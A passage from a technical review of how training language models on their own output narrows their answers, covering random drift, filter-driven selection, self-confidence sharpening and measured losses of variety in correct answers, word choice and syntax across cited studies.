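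The drift formula assumes that each round trains only on the latest output, that N stays fixed, that the model copies frequencies without bias, and that every context has its own table. The first assumption makes a large difference. In simulations with only ten samples per round, Seddik and colleagues found that training on output from the last few models delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. When each round drew from all earlier rounds and the original data, only one run in a hundred had collapsed to a single token within 500 rounds.

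Letting N grow also helps. The surviving fraction is then the product of (1 − 1/N) over all rounds, which stays above zero only if the values of 1/N have a finite sum. Increasing N by a fixed amount each round is not quite enough, but doubling it is. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove a similar result for a broad class of statistical models, in which the sample must grow faster than linearly. This hardly matters over a few rounds. Even after 100 rounds, a developer who started with 1,000 samples and increased N by 1,000 each round would lose about half a percent of the original diversity.

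Xu and colleagues also show that biased copying speeds up the collapse. Sampling at a temperature below 1 biases the copying towards common answers.

The assumption of separate tables is the least realistic, because a neural network can apply what it learns from one problem to another. Suppose 7,500 problems get 16 samples each. A method with a 5% share is missing from the samples for 44% of the problems, but it appears about 6,000 times in the whole dataset. A network also rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Drift is therefore a bigger danger to answers specific to one prompt, and to kinds of answers that are rare in the whole dataset, than to methods that are useful everywhere.

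Seddik and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on Shakespeare one character at a time. Over successive rounds of training only on generated text, its predictions moved steadily away from those of the first model. Its loss on real text also rose, though they note that the network's limited capacity might explain some of the increase.

### Selection: what a filter does over many rounds

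*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of choosing among a model's outputs. For example, an image generator may offer four pictures and let the user keep one. In general, the model produces K outputs, and a person or program picks output y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the rating of y. The next model trains only on the picked outputs.

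With many candidates, about K·p(y) of them are y. Each is picked with probability exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates, and that sum is close to K times the average of exp(r). The K cancels, which leaves

next p(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)) / (average of exp(r) under p).

A second round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r) again, so after t rounds the distribution is the starting one times exp(t·r), rescaled to add up to 1. If one output is rated one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 after one round and 148 after five.

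The same formula describes a standard form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF maximises the average of the rating r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The exact solution is the starting distribution times exp(r/β), so running the filtering loop for t rounds is equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. Each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, even though every round is ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples.

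Ferbach and colleagues then prove that the ratings converge. In each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) · variance of exp(r) / exp(r*),

where r* is the best rating available. The average can never exceed exp(r*), so the gains must shrink to nothing, and the variance with them. In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the best rating, in the same proportions relative to each other as at the start.

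The variety that remains after repeated training depends on how many outputs share the highest rating. A reward model that gives scores with several decimal places produces few exact ties, so repeated training can narrow the model to nearly a single response. Coarser scores produce more ties and therefore leave more alternatives.

The theorem assumes a fixed rating, a model that fits its training distribution perfectly, unlimited training data, and a starting model that already gives the best-rated outputs some probability. With finite data, random drift adds to the effect of selection. A small K slows the narrowing, because no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round. Including human-written data in every round can keep the model close to its starting distribution. The argument no longer holds if the rating changes as some outputs become common, because the best-rated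 outputs may then differ from round to round.

A filter can also reduce variety in a property that it does not rate directly. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier recognised with high confidence. The filter did not rate images by class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal. A text filter could have the same effect if some topics are easier for it to judge.

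### Why a correctness check can still narrow the methods

The simplest filter accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. It rates all accepted outputs equally, so in the ideal case it preserves their relative proportions. If a model gives one correct proof 30% of the time, another 10% of the time and a wrong proof otherwise, the two correct proofs make up 75% and 25% of the filtered distribution, which is still a ratio of three to one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) treats this distribution as the proper target for training with a checker because, of all distributions that contain only correct answers, it is closest to the original model.

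Reinforcement learning does not reliably keep a model's correct outputs diverse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the usual objective equals the total probability of correct outputs, however that probability is spread among them. If a problem has two correct proofs, a model that always gives the first scores as well as one that gives both. If chance or the details of training shift the model towards the first proof, the objective does not counteract the shift.

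Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can still narrow a model under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, though the penalty should help. With this penalty, training minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σ q·log(q/p), where q is the model and p the target. If the target splits evenly between two proofs and the model gives only one, this divergence is only log 2, or 0.69. The forward KL divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), is infinite in the same case, because the model gives zero probability to something the target includes. Both divergences reach zero only when the model matches the target exactly. Real training stops short of that, so the difference between them matters.

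Supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples from the starting model minimises the forward divergence. By this argument, a single round of rejection sampling should preserve more variety than reinforcement learning, but also leave some probability on poor answers. Kruszewski and colleagues tested this trade-off on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They used a family of objectives between the forward and reverse divergences. Settings near the forward end gave the best coverage, which is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, while settings near the reverse end did better on a single attempt.

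However, even a model that fits its training data perfectly can narrow if it uses several methods with different pass rates. Suppose methods A, B and C make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the model's attempts and have pass rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The filter keeps every correct solution, so it accepts 90% of the attempts with method A but only 30% of those with method C. After t rounds, a method's share is proportional to its starting share times its pass rate raised to the power t.

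| Round | A | B | C | Attempts that pass | Effective number of methods (order 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 69% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.652 | 0.261 | 0.087 | 77% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.012 | 85% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.925 | 0.073 | 0.002 | 88% | 1.3 |

This is Ferbach and colleagues' formula with the logarithm of the pass rate as the rating. Accuracy rises by 19 points entirely because the model switches methods, without getting better at any of them.

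The example assumes that each round brings new problems of the same type, and that training changes how often the model chooses each method but not how well it carries the method out. If the second round repeated the same problem and the model had copied the accepted solutions perfectly, every attempt would pass and the shares would stay at 0.652, 0.261 and 0.087. Narrowing would also stop if training raised the pass rates of B and C to A's. In practice a model probably improves somewhat at all three methods, so the table exaggerates the speed of narrowing, but the direction is the same as long as the pass rates differ.

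Whether the loss matters depends on which problems the model is given later. Method C may be the only one that works on some rare type of problem, and after five rounds the model would try it about twice in a thousand attempts.

### Sharpening: when the model judges itself

Without a checker, a developer can keep the outputs that the model itself considers most likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, built a theory of this case. They use the logarithm of a response's probability under the starting model as its rating. Putting r = log p into the solution for RLHF gives

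p · exp((log p)/β) = p^(1 + 1/β), rescaled to add up to 1.

Training thus raises every probability to a power above 1. With β = 1, it squares them, so shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number falls from 2.8 to 2.3, even though no one has checked whether any answer is right.

Over several rounds, the amount of narrowing depends on which model's confidence the filter uses. If every round uses the starting model's confidence with β = 1, the power goes up by one each time, and the first answer has an 87% share after three rounds. If each round instead uses the latest model's confidence, the power doubles each time, and the share reaches 98%.

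In majority voting, the model answers a question many times, and the developer rewards the responses that reach the most common final answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that each update raises the probability of the majority answer and lowers the probabilities of all the others by a common factor. The second and third answers in the example would keep their ratio of 3 to 2, whereas squaring changes it to 9 to 4. If the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving only that answer, whether it is right or wrong. In theory, the different lines of reasoning that lead to that answer keep their proportions, so voting removes variety in final answers first.

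Huang and colleagues regard sharpening as the reason self-training can work. A model cannot gain information about the world by reading its own output. However, it may assign its highest probability to a good response that it seldom produces, because the total probability is spread over an enormous number of possible responses. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one can be computationally intractable. Sharpening makes that response easy to sample, so the model needs less computation to use knowledge it already had.

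Training on filtered output requires the starting model to produce the best response often enough for it to appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1 divided by that response's probability. A response with a probability of one in a thousand takes on the order of a thousand samples. In theory, reinforcement learning that actively explores unusual responses can avoid needing this many samples for some classes of model.

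Their experiments support the idea within limits. They drew 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, but it did not always beat greedy decoding, which is sampling at temperature zero. For four promising combinations, they also fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. This raised accuracy by 2% to 19%, in relative terms, over the original model's greedy decoding. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best point in each training run. The method failed when the model was weak at the task, and sometimes because short responses have higher probabilities but leave out useful reasoning.

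*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives an exact condition for when sharpening improves accuracy. As the power rises, average accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability. Accuracy therefore rises if more likely responses are more often correct, and falls if they are more often wrong.

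If the three methods have pass rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, from most to least common, squaring their shares raises accuracy from 69% to 77%. If the pass rates are reversed, so that the most common method is the worst, the same squaring lowers accuracy from 51% to 43%, with the same loss of diversity.

Tomihari and Sato used a compute-intensive procedure to sample responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in proportion to the fourth power of their probabilities. This raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 51% to 71%. In a copy of the network with random weights, the procedure also produced responses with higher probabilities, but accuracy stayed at zero. They also fine-tuned the original model on 500 training problems with responses sampled in this way. Without the procedure, the fine-tuned model reached 64% with ordinary sampling and 72% at a temperature of 0.25.

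Sampling at a low temperature approximates sharpening whole responses with less compute, and it gave 68% on the original model. It raises each token's probability to a power separately, which affects variety differently. Suppose a response can begin in two equally likely ways, one with a single continuation and the other with ten equally likely continuations. Squaring each token's probability leaves the two beginnings at 50% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives weights of 0.25 for the single response and 0.0025 for each of the ten, so the first beginning gets 91% of the probability. Sharpening whole responses therefore makes an approach less likely just because it can be written out in many ways.

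In longer runs of self-judged training, He and colleagues found that the gains did not last. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting. At first it matched or beat a copy trained with the true answers. Later its agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the collapse came after about 1,000 training steps.

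They also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's most likely answer was right and only increased its confidence in that answer, as the theory predicts. Less expectedly, training on problems where the favoured answer was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems, so sharpening on one problem can carry over to others where confidence is a better guide to the right answer.

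### Telling the causes apart in an experiment

A single falling diversity score is compatible with all three causes. They make different predictions about which kinds grow and how the result depends on the amount of data:

| Cause | Kind that takes over | Repeated runs | Twice as many training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Any kind, with a chance equal to its starting share | Different winners | Narrowing at half the speed |
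| Selection | The kind the filter accepts most often | Same winner | Little change |
| Sharpening | The kind that was most common at the start | Same winner | Little change |

The most useful control is a second loop with a random filter that keeps the same number of examples as the real one. Any narrowing in that loop comes from drift or from the way the model samples and learns. Both loops need several runs with different random seeds, and diversity has to be calculated within each run and then averaged. Averaging each kind of example's share across runs first would hide drift, because the average shares stay the same even as every run narrows. The control should also sample at a temperature of 1 and without top-p, since settings that favour likely tokens would add sharpening.

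Riis compared training loops with and without a filter, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it, fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Each loop ran for ten rounds of 120,000 tokens, with five repetitions. Without a filter, rare word sequences disappeared and the model increasingly had to rely on a shorter context, which made the text more generic. The filtered loop favoured words that would let the text continue for several steps without leaving familiar sequences. It preserved the longer context better, but the text became more repetitive. Riis presents the experiment as an illustration of the mathematics and does not claim that large language models follow the same dynamics in detail.

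A finer test takes the logarithm of each kind's share after a round divided by its share before. This number rises in step with the logarithm of the acceptance rate under selection, and with the logarithm of the starting share under sharpening. Drift adds random scatter of about √((1 − p)/(pN)), where p is the kind's share and N is the number of samples. For a kind with a 5% share of 1,000 samples, the scatter is 14%, so a smaller change in a single run is weak evidence of selection or sharpening.

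Selection and sharpening are hard to tell apart when a model's most common method also has the highest acceptance rate, which is often the case because models tend to use methods that work. A better test uses problems where the most common method is accepted less often than the others. Suppose three methods have starting shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and acceptance rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Selection first makes the shares more even, raising the effective number of methods from 2.8 to 3.0 after one round, and then increases the third method's share to 83% after five rounds. Sharpening increases the first method's share from the start.

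## Whether narrower answers mean fewer errors or fewer alternatives

A model that stops making arithmetic mistakes gives fewer different answers and loses nothing useful. The argument that narrowing in general is just as harmless depends on two premises. The first is that most of the answers that disappear are wrong. The second is that the correct answers either stay as varied as before or lose only answers that are interchangeable with those that remain. Experiments support the first premise for some tasks, but correct answers usually lose variety too, and whether that matters depends on how people use the answers.

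### Two early results that seem to conflict

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with known answers. Each model then answered every question 50 times, and the researchers sorted its responses into correct and incorrect. One training loop fine-tuned the model on its correct responses, another used DPO to favour correct over incorrect ones, and a third alternated between the two. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 62% to 69% with the first loop, 71% with the second and 73% with the third. Gains generally levelled off after four or five rounds.

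For Mistral-7B, Wu and colleagues also measured diversity separately among correct and incorrect responses. They used distinct n-grams, embedding distance and, for mathematics, the share of different equations in the solutions. All three measures fell over the rounds in every loop, for both correct and incorrect responses.

The share of different equations is a weak measure here because an improving model produces more correct solutions, and a larger pool contains more repeats. But diversity also fell among incorrect solutions, where the shrinking pool should have raised the share. Average embedding distance does not have this problem with pool size. The experiment therefore counts against the premise that correct answers keep their variety.

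Wu and colleagues also collected the test problems that a later model solved at temperature zero and the first fine-tuned model did not. With up to 64 attempts at each problem, the first model solved nearly all of them at least once. So most of the improvement came from choosing answers that the first model could already produce, as the theory of sharpening predicts.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had Qwen-1.5 models check their own answers to GSM8K problems, then trained each model on the answers it had accepted. After two or three rounds, there were almost no further gains. The researchers tracked diversity with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large. The drop at large k persisted when a 72-billion-parameter model did the checking,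 but not when the researchers checked against the true answers.

Their explanation is that an imperfect checker accepts some wrong answers, and the model converges on one of these for some questions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and a harder one in 5%. During training, the checker keeps accepting a common mistake on the harder problem, and the success rates become 90% and 0.1%. A single attempt now succeeds 45% of the time on average, up from 28%, but the average chance of at least one success in 64 attempts has fallen from 98% to 53%.

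Wu and colleagues also filtered with the true answers, and they found a loss of diversity. Both results can hold because pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, make this point from the formula. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

which depends on nothing about the answers except how often they are correct.

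If two models each solve a problem half the time, both have a pass@8 of 99.6%, even if one always uses the same method and the other spreads its correct solutions evenly over four methods. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) adds a measure called distinct@K, the expected number of different correct solutions among K samples. In this example, distinct@8 is 1.0 for the first model and 2.6 for the second.

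In Song and colleagues' experiment, a perfect checker preserved the model's chance of reaching a correct answer, but their measure could not detect a loss of ways to reach it. The two experiments also used different models, and Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on the datasets' own solutions. Wu and colleagues counted successes over many attempts only for their first fine-tuned model, and Song and colleagues did not measure variety among correct answers, so neither experiment tracked both measures over the rounds.

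### How much of the loss falls on correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues tried to measure directly how much of the narrowing came from fewer errors and how much from fewer alternatives, using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its developers published the model after each stage of training, along three lines that start from the same base model. The Think line was trained to reason before answering, and the Instruct line to answer directly. The RL-Zero line skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and used only reinforcement learning.

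The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which included mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. They deleted the reasoning text before measuring anything, so the results describe only the final responses. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's:

| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
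|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the Think line had 62% less diversity than the base model, and the Instruct line had 38% less. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, so it regained diversity at this stage. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because its new data came from more sources. It then lost most of that gain during DPO. By the end of training, the effective number of different answers per prompt, measured by the Vendi Score, had fallen from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

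Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. If training had removed only errors, diversity among correct answers would have stayed the same. The next table gives this comparison for the final Instruct model, calculated from their results. GSM8K and the two MATH sets contain math problems, HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming problems, and IFEval tests whether a response follows checkable instructions such as a word limit.

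| Task | All answers, base → final | Correct answers, base → final | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.33 → 0.16 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.15 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.17 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.09 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 10% |

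The paper's text gives somewhat different shares: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is the hardest to reconcile with the detailed results, which imply 62% for the final Instruct model and 65% for the final Think model. Since 38% is 100% minus 62%, the text may give the share that disappeared with the errors. Either way, the starting premise fits HumanEval well and IFEval badly.

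These shares are also rough because a problem counts towards the diversity of correct answers only if at least two of the 16 answers are correct. Under a fifth of the base model's HumanEval answers passed, so its figure comes from the few problems that were easy for it, while the final model's figure covers nearly all of them. If easy problems have fewer different solutions, the 10% is too low. The two programming tasks show the same contrast when programs are compared by structure instead of embeddings. The average structural difference between two correct programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP and stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

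Summarisation offers some support for the view that variety and errors disappear together. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model answer without reasoning first and concluded that diversity did not recover on any task. It did stay low in mathematics, but in their own figures it roughly doubled on the three summarisation tasks, while a model acting as judge preferred the summaries much less often.

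The study is only indirect evidence about self-training, because Olmo 3 learned largely from other models. The reasoning examples for the Think line came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the Instruct line used responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A narrow range of answers may therefore come from these teacher models. The RL-Zero line is closer to self-training, since its models learned only from their own scored attempts. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average but improved little in mathematics, scoring between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They may have kept their diversity because training changed them little.

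### Reinforcement learning compared with training on accepted answers

Rath and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on its own attempts. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions, and 1,500 GSM8K problems that it solved some of the time. For rejection sampling, the model wrote eight answers per problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the shortest correct one. The other method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the trained models on 100 new problems, with 32 answers to each.

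| Measure | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of different final answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Share of different three-word phrases in correct solutions | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| pass@1 | 57% | 63% |
| pass@8 | 91% | 91% |
| pass@32 | 97% | 97% |

In every run, reinforcement learning reduced the number of different final answers and rejection sampling increased it. Each GSM8K problem has only one right answer, so most of the different answers counted are wrong. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers per problem, the difference shrank to between 2% and 3%, which means that most of the original difference was due to accuracy.

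The correct solutions are a better test of lost alternatives. After reinforcement learning, they had 15% less variety in their three-word phrases than after rejection sampling, and 14% less when the researchers cut all solutions to the same length. This result covers only two of the three runs, and it measures wording, which may vary while the method stays the same. It also compares the two trained models only with each other, so it cannot show whether either one's correct solutions had become less varied than the starting model's.

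The rejection-sampling loop left accuracy one to two percentage points below the starting model's, so the increase in different answers came partly from errors. The experiment shows that training on accepted answers need not narrow a model, but it does not show that a model can improve this way and keep its variety.

The result agrees with the theoretical argument that fine-tuning on filtered samples preserves more variety than reinforcement learning. However, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports that, on graph problems, GRPO kept more variety than a method in which a model learns from demonstrations it sampled itself. The self-distilled models gained less from extra attempts and used the narrowest range of concepts throughout training. That method differs from plain fine-tuning on correct answers, so the two papers do not contradict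 each other outright, but knowing that a model trains on its own output is evidently not enough to predict how much variety it will lose.

On 100 of the hardest problems from MATH500, Rath and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model beat their rejection-sampling model on a single attempt. Checking only pass@8 and pass@32 would have missed this difference, because the two models did not differ there. The untrained model scored above both at every number of attempts up to 16, which a comparison of only the trained models would have missed, though its lead over the reinforcement-learning model was within the range of chance.

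### Questions with no wrong answer

Oak, birch and baobab are all correct answers when someone asks a model to name a tree, so training has no errors to remove and any narrowing is a loss of alternatives. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 requests of this kind to 105 language models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. When the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

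Parikh compared single words exactly, so the results do not depend on an embedding model or a similarity threshold. The one-word limit does not explain the results either, because the models still chose "oak" 95% of the time when they could answer at any length. The models also were not just repeating common words. Among the 122 different answers they gave when asked for a word, "serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text.

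Even the alternatives were similar. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it chose mustard 91% of the time.

The survey also includes a human comparison, which neither side in the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind" had. Parikh used the first item each person gave when psychologists had earlier asked people to list members of various categories. The most common answer was more dominant among models than among people in 18 of 20 shared categories. On average, it made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. For trees, 31% of people said oak first. For fruit, 14% of people said orange first, compared with only 3 of 828 model answers.

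The comparison is inexact because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 writing lists, while the models answered with a single word. Pooling eight answers from every model also mixes repetition within a model with agreement between models. Parikh therefore also counted each model once, using its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

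Parikh then looked for the source of "serendipity" in Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data. The base model never gave the word in 199 answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave it in 27 of 198 answers, more often than any other word. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain it. Some of these show a model calling a random-word tool that a language model invented, and "serendipity" is the word this tool returns most often.

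Model-written data could plausibly lead to a shared default this way, but Parikh calls the link a correlation. Nobody has trained the model without those examples to see whether the word disappears. Later training reduced the word to 2% of Olmo's answers, and a smaller Olmo model never used it in 50 attempts. The tool examples alone therefore cannot explain why so many models from other developers produce the same word.

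For the ordinary categories, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference. Parikh checked which of the few most popular answers in each category Olmo rated most likely. The survey's favourite came first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning. But the share of Olmo's actual answers that matched the favourite rose from 23% to 54%, partly because the base model had difficulty answering questions at all.

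Diversity also falls in longer writing. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. A judging model nevertheless chose the final models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The premise that the lost answers are interchangeable is most plausible here, since a person who wants one story is better off with the narrower model. But when a developer samples 10,000 stories as training data, the lost stories will also be missing from the next model's training.

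### What the lost alternatives cost

Many systems sample several answers, then use a program to find one that works or choose the most common one. Losing alternatives does not always hurt these systems. On GSM8K, all the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, whether or not their answers were narrow.

Results were worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base model was right on 10% of single attempts and the final Think and Instruct models on 8% to 9%, but within 16 attempts the base model found a right answer to 28.5% of the questions and the final models to just over 19%. Voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception.

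On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the final Think model solved more problems than Instruct in one attempt (88% against 81%) but fewer within 16 attempts (96% against 98%). A developer who chose between them by single-attempt score would have picked the worse model for repeated sampling.

Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both solved about 49% of the algebra problems on one attempt. Voting over 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the model with more varied correct solutions and by 7 for the other. They credit this variety for the larger gain, but it cannot be the direct cause, because a vote counts only final answers and all correct solutions to a problem end in the same one. The right answer is more likely to win the vote when errors are scattered, so the more varied model probably also had more scattered errors.

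Narrowing may also make a model worse at unfamiliar problems, though the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues trained models on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from a harder benchmark. Accuracy fell over the rounds in the two loops that included fine-tuning on correct answers. It rose in the DPO loop, but the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. Wu and colleagues suspect that the loss of diversity is responsible but did not test this.

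The next round of training depends on variety more directly, since a filter can only accept what the model has sampled. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), training the control models on their own independently sampled solutions changed their chance of success within 100 or more attempts by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 percentage points on three programming benchmarks. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) reports little improvement on hard programming problems from training on correct independent samples, even with 16 times as many of them. When the model trained on samples that used deliberately different strategies, its chance of solving new problems within eight attempts more than tripled.

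In the same experiments, training on varied but incorrect responses worked better than training on correct responses sampled in the ordinary way. This undermines even the assumption that a model can stop producing wrong answers without losing anything useful. A failed attempt may contain a strategy that works on another problem, and a filter that checks only the final answer discards that strategy.

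## How vocabulary, phrasing and sentence structure narrow

A model's writing style can become less varied while its topics stay varied and its answers stay correct. Several parts of style can narrow separately. Each row of the table shows a different kind of repetition in two invented passages, one about a bakery and one about the tides.

| What repeats | Bakery passage | Tides passage |
|---|---|---|
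| Vocabulary | The shop has an intricate layout. | High water follows an intricate timetable. |
| Stock phrase | Rye plays a crucial role in its success. | The Moon plays a crucial role in the tides. |
| Sentence template | The loaf is a dense and fragrant treat. | The sea is a deep and restless place. |
| Syntax | The baker shapes the dough. The oven browns the crust. | The Moon pulls the water. The water covers the beach. |
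| Response format | Heading, three bullet points, conclusion | Heading, three bullet points, conclusion |

A sentence template is a fixed sequence of word types, here article, noun, verb, article, adjective, "and", adjective, noun. Syntax is the wider range of constructions, and neither passage has a question, a passive or a subordinate clause. Both passages would pass a correctness check and count as two topics. Distinct-n would detect the stock phrase but miss the template, because the template's content words all differ.

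### Six rounds of summaries, abstracts and stories

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured the diversity of wording, syntax and meaning separately over six rounds of training. They first fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on human-written examples of three tasks: summarising news, completing a scientific abstract from its title and first sentence, and writing a story from a short prompt. The fine-tuned model generated a response to every training prompt, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M on those responses. In the main experiment, they did not filter the responses.

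For wording, the researchers used distinct-n and similar scores. For meaning, they used the mean pairwise distance between sentence embeddings. They devised a new score for syntax. A parser draws each sentence as a tree that links every word to the word it depends on, an algorithm places trees of similar shape close together, and the score is the average distance between them. The table gives each score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for human text, the first model and the sixth model:

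| Task | Different three-word phrases | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Between the first and sixth models, syntactic diversity fell by about half in news and stories, faster than phrase diversity. In abstracts, it rose at first and ended slightly above the first model's level. Diversity of meaning hardly changed, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training on model output narrows form more than content. That conclusion needs some caution because every model responded to the same varied, human-written prompts, which kept the topics different, and because mean pairwise distance is insensitive to losses in a set that is already diverse.

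Stock phrases also spread. Many abstracts in the original data contain a link to the paper's code. After a few rounds, the model was adding several such links to a single abstract.

Guo and colleagues report that stories lost the most diversity, which they attribute to the prompt determining so little of the text. A story prompt averages 30 tokens and the story 389, whereas a news summary condenses 386 tokens into 28. The first model already falls well short of human variety when it has to invent so much, and later models learn only from its narrower stories. Their figures support this for vocabulary, where the share of different words fell by 73% in stories, 50% in news and 45% in abstracts from human text to the sixth model. But phrase diversity fell most in abstracts, and syntactic diversity fell most in news. The tasks also used different sampling settings, from a temperature of 0.3 for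 news to 0.7 for stories, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of how much the model has to invent.

### More connectives, fewer passives

A single syntax score does not identify which constructions a model stops using. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, therefore counted 17 preselected features of style in the output of five base models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, OPT-1.3B, and three Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion. Liu followed each model through eleven rounds, the original and ten retrained versions. For each retraining, the model continued 32 sentence openings to produce 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, then trained on all of them, with no human text added.

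The table gives the changes for GPT-2. Liu's "structural depth" is the smallest number of nested grammatical relations that a feature needs.

| Depth | Change in frequency from first to last round | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Connectives such as "however" +126%, hedges such as "perhaps" +44%, em dashes +29%, exclamation marks −99% | +25% |
| 1 | Regular past tense +80%, "and" or "but" opening a sentence +19%, coordination −14%, quotation marks −15%, semicolons −64%, colons −65% | −10% |
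| 2 | Adverbial clauses +2%, relative clauses −28%, irregular past tense −52%, passives −56%, parentheses −57%, question marks −92% | −47% |
| 3 | Subjunctives −53% | −53% |

Passives fell to 33% of their original frequency after four rounds of training, then rose to 45%. Subjunctives fell to 34%, then rose to 47%.

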